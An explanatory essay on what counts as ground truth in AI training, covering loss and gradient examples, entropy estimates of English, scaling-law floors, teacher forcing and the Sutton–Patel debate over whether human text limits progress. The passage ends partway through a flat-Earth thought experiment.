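# Human text, labels and judgements as the ground truth of AI training, and whether they limit progress

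## What ground truth means in machine learning

In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Ground truth is whatever they treat as correct when they train or score a model. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff trace the phrase to remote sensing in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026). Since the 1960s, it has meant measurements made at ground level in that field, as opposed to inferences from images made far above. In machine learning, it also covers the word "dog" that a stranger typed under a photograph, a radiologist's outline of a tumour, a thermometer reading and the next word of a novel, so it can include opinions and mistakes as well as facts.

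### How training uses a target

A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of them. In each cycle of training, the model takes an example and produces an output. A formula called the loss turns the gap between that output and the target into a single number. An algorithm then works out which direction to move each parameter to make the loss smaller, and moves it a little that way. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the standard names, which are gradient descent for this gradual reduction of the loss and backpropagation for the algorithm that carries it out in a neural network.

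A model with one parameter, for example, might predict the price of a flat as *w* times the number of rooms, with *w* starting at 3. For a two-room flat that sold for 10 (in tens of thousands of euros), the model outputs 6. If the loss is the squared gap between the two, it is (10 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −2 × 2 × (10 − 6) = −16, so a larger *w* would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises by 1.6 to 4.6, the output becomes 9.2, and the loss falls to 0.64.

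Now suppose a clerk had typed 1 instead of 10. The loss starts at 25 and the slope is +20, so *w* drops from 3 to 1 and the model prices the flat at 2. The loss has fallen to 1 even though the prediction has moved further from the real price, because the procedure compares the prediction only with the recorded target and never checks that target against the real price.

### Target, label and ground truth

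The target is the answer that training pushes the output towards. For example, if a person looks at a photograph of a husky in the snow and picks "dog" from a list, "dog" becomes the target. It is also a label, because a person attached it to the example. The model outputs a probability for each word on the list, and training raises the probability of "dog" by reducing the loss (usually cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the target shrinks). If the developers later mark the model right for answering "dog" and wrong for anything else, "dog" is also the ground truth. If the animal were actually a wolf, "dog" would still be the target, the label and the ground truth, even though it would be false.

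When a language model learns to predict the next word, the target comes from the text itself, so nobody has to label it. Suppose someone wrote "The dog ran across the lawn". If the model is given the first five words, the target is "lawn". That word is ground truth in the sense that the writer wrote it, though "road" would also have been good English.

People in the field disagree about how much truth the term implies. Google's glossary defines ground truth as reality, "the thing that actually happened", and gives the example of whether a first-year student graduates within six years. No expert has to judge whether that happened. But the glossary also uses "ground truth" for the tumours in a table of tumour predictions, and in a hospital the entry in such a table is normally a doctor's finding.

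Högberg and colleagues treat cases like the tumour table as normal. They argue that people construct every ground truth, because people decide what to measure, which categories exist and whose judgement to accept. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, with labels drawn from a field guide. Its makers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", and nobody using the data today can tell which species those were. In another example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which figure matters depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need all 14 distinctions.

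*Discipline and Label* (2024), a paper on the history and sociology of data annotation, describes ground truth as essentially a construct of human consensus. That seems too strong for a record of whether a student graduated, or for a thermometer reading, even if someone had to decide where to put the thermometer. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* lists human labelling, sensor data and simulation as separate sources of ground truth. The difference between them matters a good deal for whether models need people.

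Where people do supply the labels, a small formula describes how the labels can go wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adapts it from the classical theory of measurement:

*Y*<sub>ijt</sub> = *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *ε*<sub>ijt</sub>

Here *μ*<sub>j</sub> is the true label of item *j*, *Y*<sub>ijt</sub> is the label that annotator *i* gave it on occasion *t*, and *ε*<sub>ijt</sub> is the error. If errors are random and independent, asking several people and averaging will shrink them. The paper's point is that errors are often nothing of the kind: some items are harder than others, some annotators are less reliable, and the same annotator does worse on some days. Averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares. If three people all take the wolf for a husky because there is a sledge in the picture, a majority vote returns "dog" unanimously. (The formula also presumes that there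 is one true label to miss. That is fair for species and much less fair for whether a joke is offensive.)

### Three kinds of learning

In supervised learning, the targets are labels, which are answers that a person, or an instrument a person set up, has attached to each example. The model learns to reproduce these answers.

In self-supervised learning, the targets are parts of the data. Developers hide the next word of a text, or a patch of an image, and train the model to fill it in. This still requires text, but it doesn't require annotators, so developers can train on more text than any workforce could label.

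Reinforcement learning has no target in this sense. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The model acts and receives a reward, a number for how well things went. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A program that loses a game of chess may get a 0 at the end, which does not show which move was bad or what the good move would have been.

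In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from the rules of a game, from a person's judgement of an answer, or from a reward model, which developers train on such judgements to score answers in people's place. For mathematics and code, lecture slides from Calvin University describe rewards from a verifier, a program that checks the computed answer or runs the test suite (hence "verifiable rewards"). So reinforcement learning may or may not rely on human judgement. Developers usually train a modern chatbot on raw text first, then on answers that people wrote for it, then on rewards.

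### Four things that people supply

"Human data" and "human feedback" are loose phrases, and people use each for at least four contributions.

The largest source of ground truth by volume is text that people wrote, almost always for purposes other than teaching machines. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) survey where this text comes from: web pages, Wikipedia, forums such as Reddit, public code, scientific papers, and books (one early collection held over 11,000 from self-publishing sites). The largest text collections contain over one hundred trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process.

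Labels are data that people produce on purpose. Some take only a click on "dog", while others take much longer. Högberg and colleagues mention a project in which experienced neurologists spent hours painting regions onto slices of brain scans. A worked answer that an expert writes for a model to imitate is also a label, since it is a target attached to an example. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a report that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

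Judgements of model outputs are human feedback in the narrow sense. The model answers first, and a person then rates the answer or picks the better of two. The person therefore only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one.

The last category is the tasks and tests on which developers train models. Here a person supplies a problem, a setting to work in and a way of checking the result, together called an environment, rather than an answer or an opinion of one. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) draws on an account by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure of a leading model. A model may solve the problem in a way the engineer never thought of, but the engineer still chose the problem and decided what would count as solving it.

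A model can stop depending on one of these and still depend on the others. For instance, replacing human raters with a test suite removes their judgements, but someone still has to write the tests.

### Labelled data as a check on progress

A check can be a measurement or a brake, and labelled data is both.

Developers use ground truth to measure whether one model is better than another. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by all predictions, where "correct" means "agrees with the label". A model with 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%. In Google's tumour table, the model agrees with the ground truth in 470 of 477 cases, or 98.5%. The other seven count as the model's errors, even if the doctor who labelled them was mistaken. If the doctor was wrong in two of them, the model's correct answers in those cases lower its score, while a model that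 matched all the doctor's labels, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

The measurement can also overstate a model's performance. Högberg and colleagues cite work on open collections of MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. In that work, performance fell by 47% when researchers applied the model to newly collected scans.

Labelled data can hold back progress when it is scarce. *Discipline and Label* credits labelled data and computing power with driving progress in AI, and if that is right, a shortage of either would slow it. Old choices about how to prepare data can also hold back progress. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s. Its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because the computers of the time could not handle larger ones. Researchers have since trained thousands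 of digit classifiers at the smaller size, and those classifiers cannot read the original scans or images from a present-day scanner unless the images are shrunk first.

When a model becomes nearly as good as the people who labelled its data, their labels both measure its progress and limit it. Högberg and colleagues call this a conundrum, because developers want to surpass a human ability while using human answers both to train the model and to decide whether it has succeeded.

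### The argument for a human limit

That conundrum is part of a larger argument, which people tend to make in fragments. Its conclusion, as a writer in Scientific American put it in August 2023, is that ChatGPT cannot learn, improve or even stay up to date without humans. The full argument has three premises.

1. What a model learns from comes from people.
2. A model trained on what people supply cannot become better than they are.
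3. No other source of correction can replace people.

The conclusion is that without people, improvement stops or slows to the pace of human work.

Defenders of the first premise can point to the four contributions above. Forethought describes an existing human reservoir that developers draw on when they filter internet text, pay experts for demonstrations and build environments in which a model must replicate software that humans wrote.

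There are two arguments for the second premise. The first is about imitation. Silver and Sutton hold that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but likely cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, since the data doesn't contain theorems that nobody has found yet. They add that a model trained to reason from the human thoughts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism. The second argument is that if a person's opinion is the reward, the model cannot discover a strategy that the person fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". Yang and colleagues raise the same worry more tentatively, suggesting that once a model matches its supervisors, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it.

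Reed uses a version of the third premise to argue against the idea that AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre would soon become superhuman at everything. He argues that without access to the ground truth for a skill, such systems could hardly tell whether they were improving at it. His evidence is SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted. His premise isn't limited to "people", though. He expects AI systems to get correction from voters, customers and markets once companies deploy them widely.

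Few of these writers accept the whole argument. Silver and Sutton grant most of the first two premises, at least for today's language models, but reject the third. They want to replace human judgement with what they call grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the tensile strength of a material. Silver has a stake in this because he left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence on the bet that reinforcement learning can achieve what language models cannot. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect language models to advance considerably. Forethought accepts that data gets harder to improve above a "human-quality ceiling", but expects progress to slow there rather than stop.

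The argument is ambiguous in two places. "Better than they are" might mean better than the typical contributor, better than the best living expert, or better than everything the contributors know between them, and a model could surpass the typical contributor while falling well short of the expert. The conclusion might be that improvement stops altogether, which would require that there be no substitute for people at all. A weaker conclusion, that improvement slows to the pace of human work, would follow if substitutes exist but people have to build each one, at something like one engineer-week apiece.

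## How next-word prediction turns human text into training targets

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in text that people wrote.

### One training step

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. The targets are the same text shifted by one position, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes it. If each word in "The cat sat on the mat" is a token, the input is "The cat sat on the" and the targets are "cat sat on the mat". The target after "The" is "cat", the target after "The cat" is "sat", and so on. Six tokens therefore yield five targets.

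At each position, the model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z*<sub>j</sub> is the score of token *j*, its probability is

*p*<sub>j</sub> = *e*<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>k</sub></sup>

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, "mat", "floor" and "sofa", and the model gave them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

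The loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the writer put "floor", the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and bits are the unit for base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is 0.693 nats when the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 nats when it gave 0.01, so the loss is large when the model gave a very low probability to what a person wrote. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all positions.

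Training then needs the slope of the loss with respect to each score. The loss at one position is ln Σ<sub>k</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>k</sub></sup> minus the score of the target. The slope of the logarithm with respect to *z*<sub>j</sub> is just *p*<sub>j</sub>, and subtracting the target's score takes away 1 for the target and nothing for the other tokens. The result is

slope for token *j* = *p*<sub>j</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub>

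where *y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. In other words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. In the example, the slopes are +0.665 for "mat", −0.755 for "floor" and +0.09 for "sofa". Moving each score against its slope with a step size of 1 changes the scores to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.09. The probability of "floor" rises to 55% and the loss falls to 0.60. (In a real model, the scores cannot move freely, because training can change them only through parameters that all positions share.)

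As with the mistyped price of the flat, nothing in the formula checks whether "floor" was true, apt or well written.

### Why nobody has to label the text

Developers don't need annotators for next-word prediction because the writer of the text has already supplied every target word, perhaps decades ago and for reasons unrelated to machines.

The "self" in self-supervised learning therefore refers to how developers obtain the targets, not who made them. A person chose the word "floor", just as a person chose the label "dog" for the photograph of the husky. So the first premise of the argument for a human limit, that what a model learns from comes from people, still holds when there are no annotators.

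An annotator who labels photographs for a dataset is at least trying to label them correctly, but the writer of a forum post whose words become training targets may have been joking, guessing or lying. Raschka points out that next-token prediction provides no labels for factual correctness, helpfulness or instruction following.

### The optimum is the human distribution

Suppose that when people continue "The cat sat on the", half of them write "mat", a quarter write "floor" and a quarter write "sofa". A model that predicts exactly these proportions pays 1 bit when the word is "mat" and 2 bits when it is "floor" or "sofa". Its average loss is

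½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

No other prediction does as well:

| Probability of "mat", "floor", "sofa" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.50 |
| 33⅓% each | 1.58 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.82 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3.34 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite |

Training settles there because the gradient averages to zero. When the model gives "mat" 50%, the slope for "mat" is −0.5 in the half of cases where the writer chose it and +0.5 in the other half. If the model gave "mat" 80%, the slopes would be −0.2 and +0.8, and on average they would push its probability back down.

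This holds for any set of proportions. If *p* is the distribution of what people write next and *q* is the model's prediction, the average loss is

*L*(*q*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The entropy floor, *H*(*p*), is the entropy of the human distribution, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 1.5 bits in the example. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*). It measures how far the prediction is from the human proportions, and it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only this term. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states that minimising the expected loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the data's distribution and the model's.

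So the best next-word predictor gives each word the probability that people would write it next. Even if every critic agreed that "mat" was the best ending, a model certain of "mat" would have the worst loss in the table. Likewise, if three in ten writers would give a false date at a certain point in a text, a model must give that date a 30% probability to reach the lowest loss.

The model's prediction depends on all the text that came before. A false date is less likely after a page of careful history than after a page of boasting. The optimal prediction is therefore a separate distribution for each context, and it doesn't describe one average person.

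The training objective does not reward a continuation for being better than the one somebody wrote, which supports the claim that imitation cannot take a model beyond people. But people cannot match the human distribution themselves, because a writer produces one continuation and could not say how often everybody else would have chosen another. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites an earlier finding that language models are already better than people at predicting the next token of web text.

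### Shannon's guessing game

Nobody can list all the ways people would continue a real sentence, so researchers estimate the floor indirectly. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated it using a human reader in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He reduced English to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely at every point, each would carry about 4.75 bits.

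Shannon had a subject guess each letter of an unfamiliar passage until the answer was right, and recorded the number of guesses. The main experiment used 100 samples of fifteen letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. In a similar test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first attempt 80 times out of 100.

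To turn guesses into bits, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the numbers of guesses, the twin could recover the whole text. The numbers therefore carry as much information as the text, and their easily calculated entropy gives an upper bound on the entropy of English.

The same guess counts can come from text with different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose the subject gets the letter on the first guess 75% of the time and on the second guess 25% of the time. Every letter might be a 75–25 choice between two candidates, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty per letter. Or half the letters might be certain and the other half a choice between two equally likely candidates, which averages 0.5 bits. Shannon's lower bound is calculated from the second case, in which the candidates at each point are equally likely.

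With 100 letters known, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter. Shannon warned that his samples were small and that he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, although rough calculations left him fairly confident of both bounds. He also expected the figure to fall if the guesser could use structure across paragraphs and chapters. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii object that Shannon had only one subject. They repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with online workers.

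### Cover and King's bets

Counting guesses discards the guesser's confidence. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, recovered it by having people bet. The gambler divides all available capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the symbol that actually comes next pays 27 for 1. If *S*<sub>n</sub> is the capital after *n* bets, starting from 1, the estimate is

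*H* = (1 − (1/*n*) log<sub>27</sub> *S*<sub>n</sub>) × log<sub>2</sub> 27 bits per symbol

A gambler with no idea what comes next spreads the money evenly across the symbols and breaks even every time, which gives an estimate of 4.75 bits. A gambler who always bets half the capital on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5 per bet, which gives exactly 1 bit, or minus the base-2 logarithm of one half. In general, the estimate is the average of minus the base-2 logarithm of the share placed on the actual symbol. This is the cross-entropy loss of a language model, with shares of money in place of probabilities.

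Bad betting can only push the estimate up. Debowski (2018) gives the underlying theorem that, in the long run, the estimate stays at or above the true entropy rate. Cover and King's gamblers bet on the same biography Shannon used, and their pooled bets gave an estimate of 1.25 bits per character. Kontoyiannis gives the range of Cover and King's estimates as 1.25 to 1.35. These estimates are at the top of Shannon's range, but they are upper limits, so the true entropy rate could be much lower.

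### The constant in the Chinchilla formula

Researchers can now estimate the floor from the other direction, by training many models and working out where their losses are heading. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced a model named Chinchilla, fits the results of over 400 training runs with the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

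Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The term with *N* shrinks as models grow, and the term with *D* shrinks as they train on more text. *E* is the loss that would remain for a model with unlimited size and data, and the paper equates it with the entropy of natural text.

The original fit gave *E* = 1.69 nats per token, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not reproduce it. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the same formula, and got 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the results differed because it had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early.

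The correction looks small but matters for how much room is left. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92, of which 0.23 lies above the floor. The refitted one gives 1.97, of which 0.16 lies above it, so nearly a third of the apparent room for improvement disappears. In both versions, around nine tenths of Chinchilla's loss was already floor. If a token averages about four characters, 1.82 nats per token is roughly 0.65 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. (The texts and alphabets are different, so the agreement is only rough.)

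### How firm the floor is

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons, some of them statistical, to doubt any single value of *E*. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines six Pythia models and finds that leaving *E* out of the formula changes the fitted exponent for model size by a factor of nearly two. An error in the estimated floor therefore distorts the estimate of how quickly the loss approaches it as models grow, and vice versa.

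Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, reanalysed four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for other values of the curve's constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Poor optimisation caused only some of this spread. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

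The floor also depends on how much of the text the predictor has, so there is no single floor. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's game with four language models in place of a person. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses fell within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off on web text, though they seemed to plateau on poetry. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly on web text beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline reflects a property of English rather than of any one model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing different classes of model trained on different amounts of text.

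This may be why Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate a floor of 0.317 nats (0.46 bits) per byte for web text from August 2026, which is below Shannon's lower bound for readers given 100 letters of context. They give a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats and call the uncertainty about this floor the most important limitation of their results.

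Predictability also depends on the kind of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.56 nats per token (about 1 bit per character) for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 Reddit stories. Children's stories were more predictable and poetry was less so.

For computer code, the floor might be close to zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a rival formula called Farseer, which allows for this, and argues that a long enough stretch of code occurs only once in any finite collection, so only one continuation is possible there and no uncertainty remains. This is true of the collection, but it is weaker evidence about how predictable programmers are. A model could reach zero by memorising every file, even if the programmer who wrote a file might have written the next line differently.

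*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a resolvable part, which more context can remove, and a subjective part, which nothing can remove. For example, if the previous paragraph mentions that the room has no furniture, that rules out "sofa". But if the writer would have been equally happy with "mat" or "floor", no amount of earlier text will determine which one appears. Making the model larger or training it on more data changes neither part.

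A model's loss could be very close to the floor on any of these estimates, and the model could still become much more capable by learning from human text. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are commas, common words and the ends of names. If one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a difficult argument, and a better model cuts the surprise at those tokens from 10 bits to zero, the average loss falls by only a thousandth of a bit.

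### Teacher forcing, and a task on which it fails

The mathematics above identifies the best possible predictor. It does not guarantee that training will find it.

During training, the model always receives the writer's actual words up to the current position, whatever it predicted. If the text begins "The cat" and the model gave "dog" the highest probability after "The", it still makes its next prediction from "The cat". This is called teacher forcing. It is efficient because the computer can score every position in a text at once, using a mask to keep the model from using later tokens. When people use the finished model, it has no writer's next word to follow, so it adds its own token to the context and continues from there.

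Critics have long worried that errors will accumulate when a model continues its own output instead of human text. With a 1% chance of error per token, a model has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this the lesser problem. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it, so a good enough next-token predictor can represent anything that people write. If the individual predictions are good, a program that checks the output and backtracks might also correct the errors. Their main objection is that teacher forcing can fail to produce a model that predicts well.

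They show this with a puzzle. Several paths lead outwards from one central point, and every point has a number. The model receives the centre, the end of one path and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end. Suppose the centre is 7, with one path running 7–12–31–90 and another running 7–4–58–26, and the given end is 26. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because only 58 leads to 26 and only 4 leads to 58. The answer is 7, 4, 58, 26.

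Under teacher forcing, however, the model already has 4 in its input when it predicts 58. It only needs to look up which number follows 4 in the list, and it can find 26 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The model learns this lookup easily, and after that it learns nothing more from those later numbers.

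The first step, from 7 to 4, is now the only target that requires the model to work backwards from the goal. If any link in the backward chain is wrong, the answer is essentially random, so the model gets no partial credit for having most of the links right. With *c* candidate operations for each of *l* links, there are *c*<sup>*l*</sup> possible combinations.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such puzzles, including GPT-2 large and a model with the quite different Mamba architecture. The models learned to answer every training puzzle correctly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, about 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers started a model on a random path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

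The same models solved the puzzle when the researchers reversed the answers, so that the models wrote 26 first and worked back to 7. The researchers also hid the correct answer during training by putting meaningless tokens in its place. The models then usually failed to learn even the training puzzles, but on some easier puzzles they learned to plan the whole path.

Later papers broadly confirm the failure but do not settle how general it is. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the chance-level results. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of the usual type can represent the solution, but that it was still an open question whether they could learn it through teacher forcing. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tests training methods that make the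 model predict further ahead, and calls the results suggestive of an improvement but not conclusive.

The answers in the puzzle were all correct, but a finished answer hides the order in which someone would have to work it out. Writing the same answers in a different order solved the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even an infinite supply of the original answers would not have helped, so the failure is not evidence that models run out of things to learn from people. They suspect that novels have the same defect, since an author may settle the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book. A model trained on the finished novel might learn to resolve conflicts plausibly without learning to plan them, although they concede that this is hard to test.

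Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that next-token prediction can teach a model some tasks it could not otherwise learn if the training text gives the intermediate steps before the answer. In their puzzle, those steps would be the path written backwards from the goal, which the training text left out.

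## Whether human text counts as ground truth

If a model predicts "floor" after "The cat sat on the", the prediction can be right because it matches what the writer wrote, because it matches where the cat was, or because it is useful, for instance to someone looking for the cat. The text supplies a target only for what the writer wrote. How much a model can learn from it about the cat, or about finding the cat, depends on how the text came to be written.

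### Four kinds of text

It is a common misconception that people use only a tenth of their brains. If a blogger wrote this, a model trained on the blog would lower its loss by predicting "tenth", which is the correct next word even though the claim is false.

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The duke poured the poison into the tea". The duke never existed, so a model that predicts "tea" can be right only about the novel. Novels do carry some information about the world, since real poisoners do put poison in drinks, but the training loss doesn't distinguish that information from what the novelist made up.

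A correct proof is different, because what the writer wrote is also true. To show that two odd numbers add up to an even one, a textbook might write (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b* + 1). Anyone can check this without trusting the author, but training doesn't check it. A model that gave most of its probability to 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, which is equally correct, would have a higher loss than one that favoured the textbook's version. If the textbook contained an error, the model would be trained to predict the error.

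A laboratory log comes closest to ground truth about the world. If a chemist heating a liquid writes "14:05, 71.3 degrees", she has copied the digits from a thermometer, so a model that gets better at predicting such entries is learning something about how liquids heat up. This assumes that she read the thermometer correctly and didn't invent the number. The log also covers only what she tried. If she never heated the liquid above 80 degrees, no entry shows what happens at 90, and whether she should have heated it at all depends on what she wanted to make.

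Human text is therefore an exact record of what people wrote, and second-hand evidence of very uneven quality about everything else.

### Sutton's argument that text contains no ground truth

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-author of the essay on the "Era of Experience", goes further. In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, put to him the common view that imitating people gives a model a good prior, meaning a stock of initial knowledge that later learning can refine. Sutton disagreed, and his reasons form a chain:

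1. A language model has no goal. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting tokens is not a goal in his sense, because the predictions do not influence which tokens arrive.
2. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say. There is one thing to say and another thing to say, and nothing ranks them.
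3. If there is no right thing to say, there is no ground truth. A model in use outputs something and gets no feedback about what it should have output.
4. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what the truth is. Without ground truth, there is nothing for the belief to be about, so what the model learned from text is not prior knowledge.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is whatever brings reward, so a system can test what people have already told it. Sutton also accepts a simpler kind of ground truth, in which a system predicts what will happen and then observes the result. He argues that language models don't do this. In his view, they can predict what a person would say, but it is the person who has a model of the world.

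Patel replied that a model trained on next-token prediction does predict what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action for the model to copy, not the world's response to something the model did.

This is only half right. In the laboratory log entry "I added the acid and the liquid turned red", the word "red" records what happened when the chemist acted. Under teacher forcing, however, the log continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, so the model gets no information about what would have followed from its own choice.

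The two also disagreed about whether language models respond to surprise. Sutton said that a language model will not change when something unexpected happens. This is true of a finished model's parameters, which normally stay fixed during use, but not of a model in training. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again, which is a kind of adjustment within a single text. He also asked why a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't count as having the goal of solving problems. Sutton allowed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

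In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later conceded that what a person was likely to say is not ground truth, but he thinks learning it obviously helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. He argues that developers could not have trained a model from scratch to win Olympiad gold by rewarding correct answers, because a model that outputs random tokens never produces a correct answer to reward. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, and adds that a fuel can run out and still have been necessary for developing its replacement.

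Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true token. This is a weaker point, because a reward, unlike the next word of a text, does not show what the right choice was, and because actions in reinforcement learning usually change what happens next.

His point about usefulness is much harder for Sutton to answer, because it breaks the chain at the last step. Imagine a scribe who copies out a table of tides and has never seen the sea. The scribe's only standard is whether the copy matches the original. A sailor who later uses the copy can test every line of it against the water, and will do far better with it than with no table. The table was about the tides all along, even though nothing in the copying depended on them. Similarly, a model's knowledge can be about something before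 the model has any way to test it. (If the original table was wrong, the sailor will find out and the scribe won't, and that part of Sutton's argument survives.)

The disagreement is also about what "ground truth" means. The next word in a text counts as ground truth in the usual machine-learning sense, but Sutton uses the term more narrowly, for something that can correct a system while it is acting.

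### What Sutton said in 2026

Sutton returned to the subject in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode. By then he and Javed, his former student, had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, so he has a commercial stake in the question. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and estimated that language use makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

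Richard Sutton was friendlier to prior knowledge than his 2025 argument would suggest. He said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice people attached to existing human knowledge have tended to dismiss learning. This isn't quite a change of mind, since he had told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle. He also saw two ways in which language models could support *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay arguing that methods which scale with computation beat methods built on human knowledge. They already support it because they used enormous amounts of computation to absorb the internet. They may also come to support it if reliance on a finite internet ends up holding them back.

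Sutton also said that the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people did a lot of post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text), made sure the knowledge was correct, and then froze it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no truth for the model's knowledge to be about, because if people can correct the knowledge, it can be correct or incorrect. His remaining objection is about who does the correcting and when it stops, and this objection is much more plausible than the claim that text contains no ground truth.

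### A world where everyone believes the Earth is flat

In 2026, David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, proposed a thought experiment about how far a language model can correct errors in human text using only that text. He asked whether a model trained in a world where everyone believes that the Earth is flat would keep that belief.

The best next-word predictor matches what people write, so if every writer followed "The Earth is" with "flat", it would give "flat" a probability of 100%.

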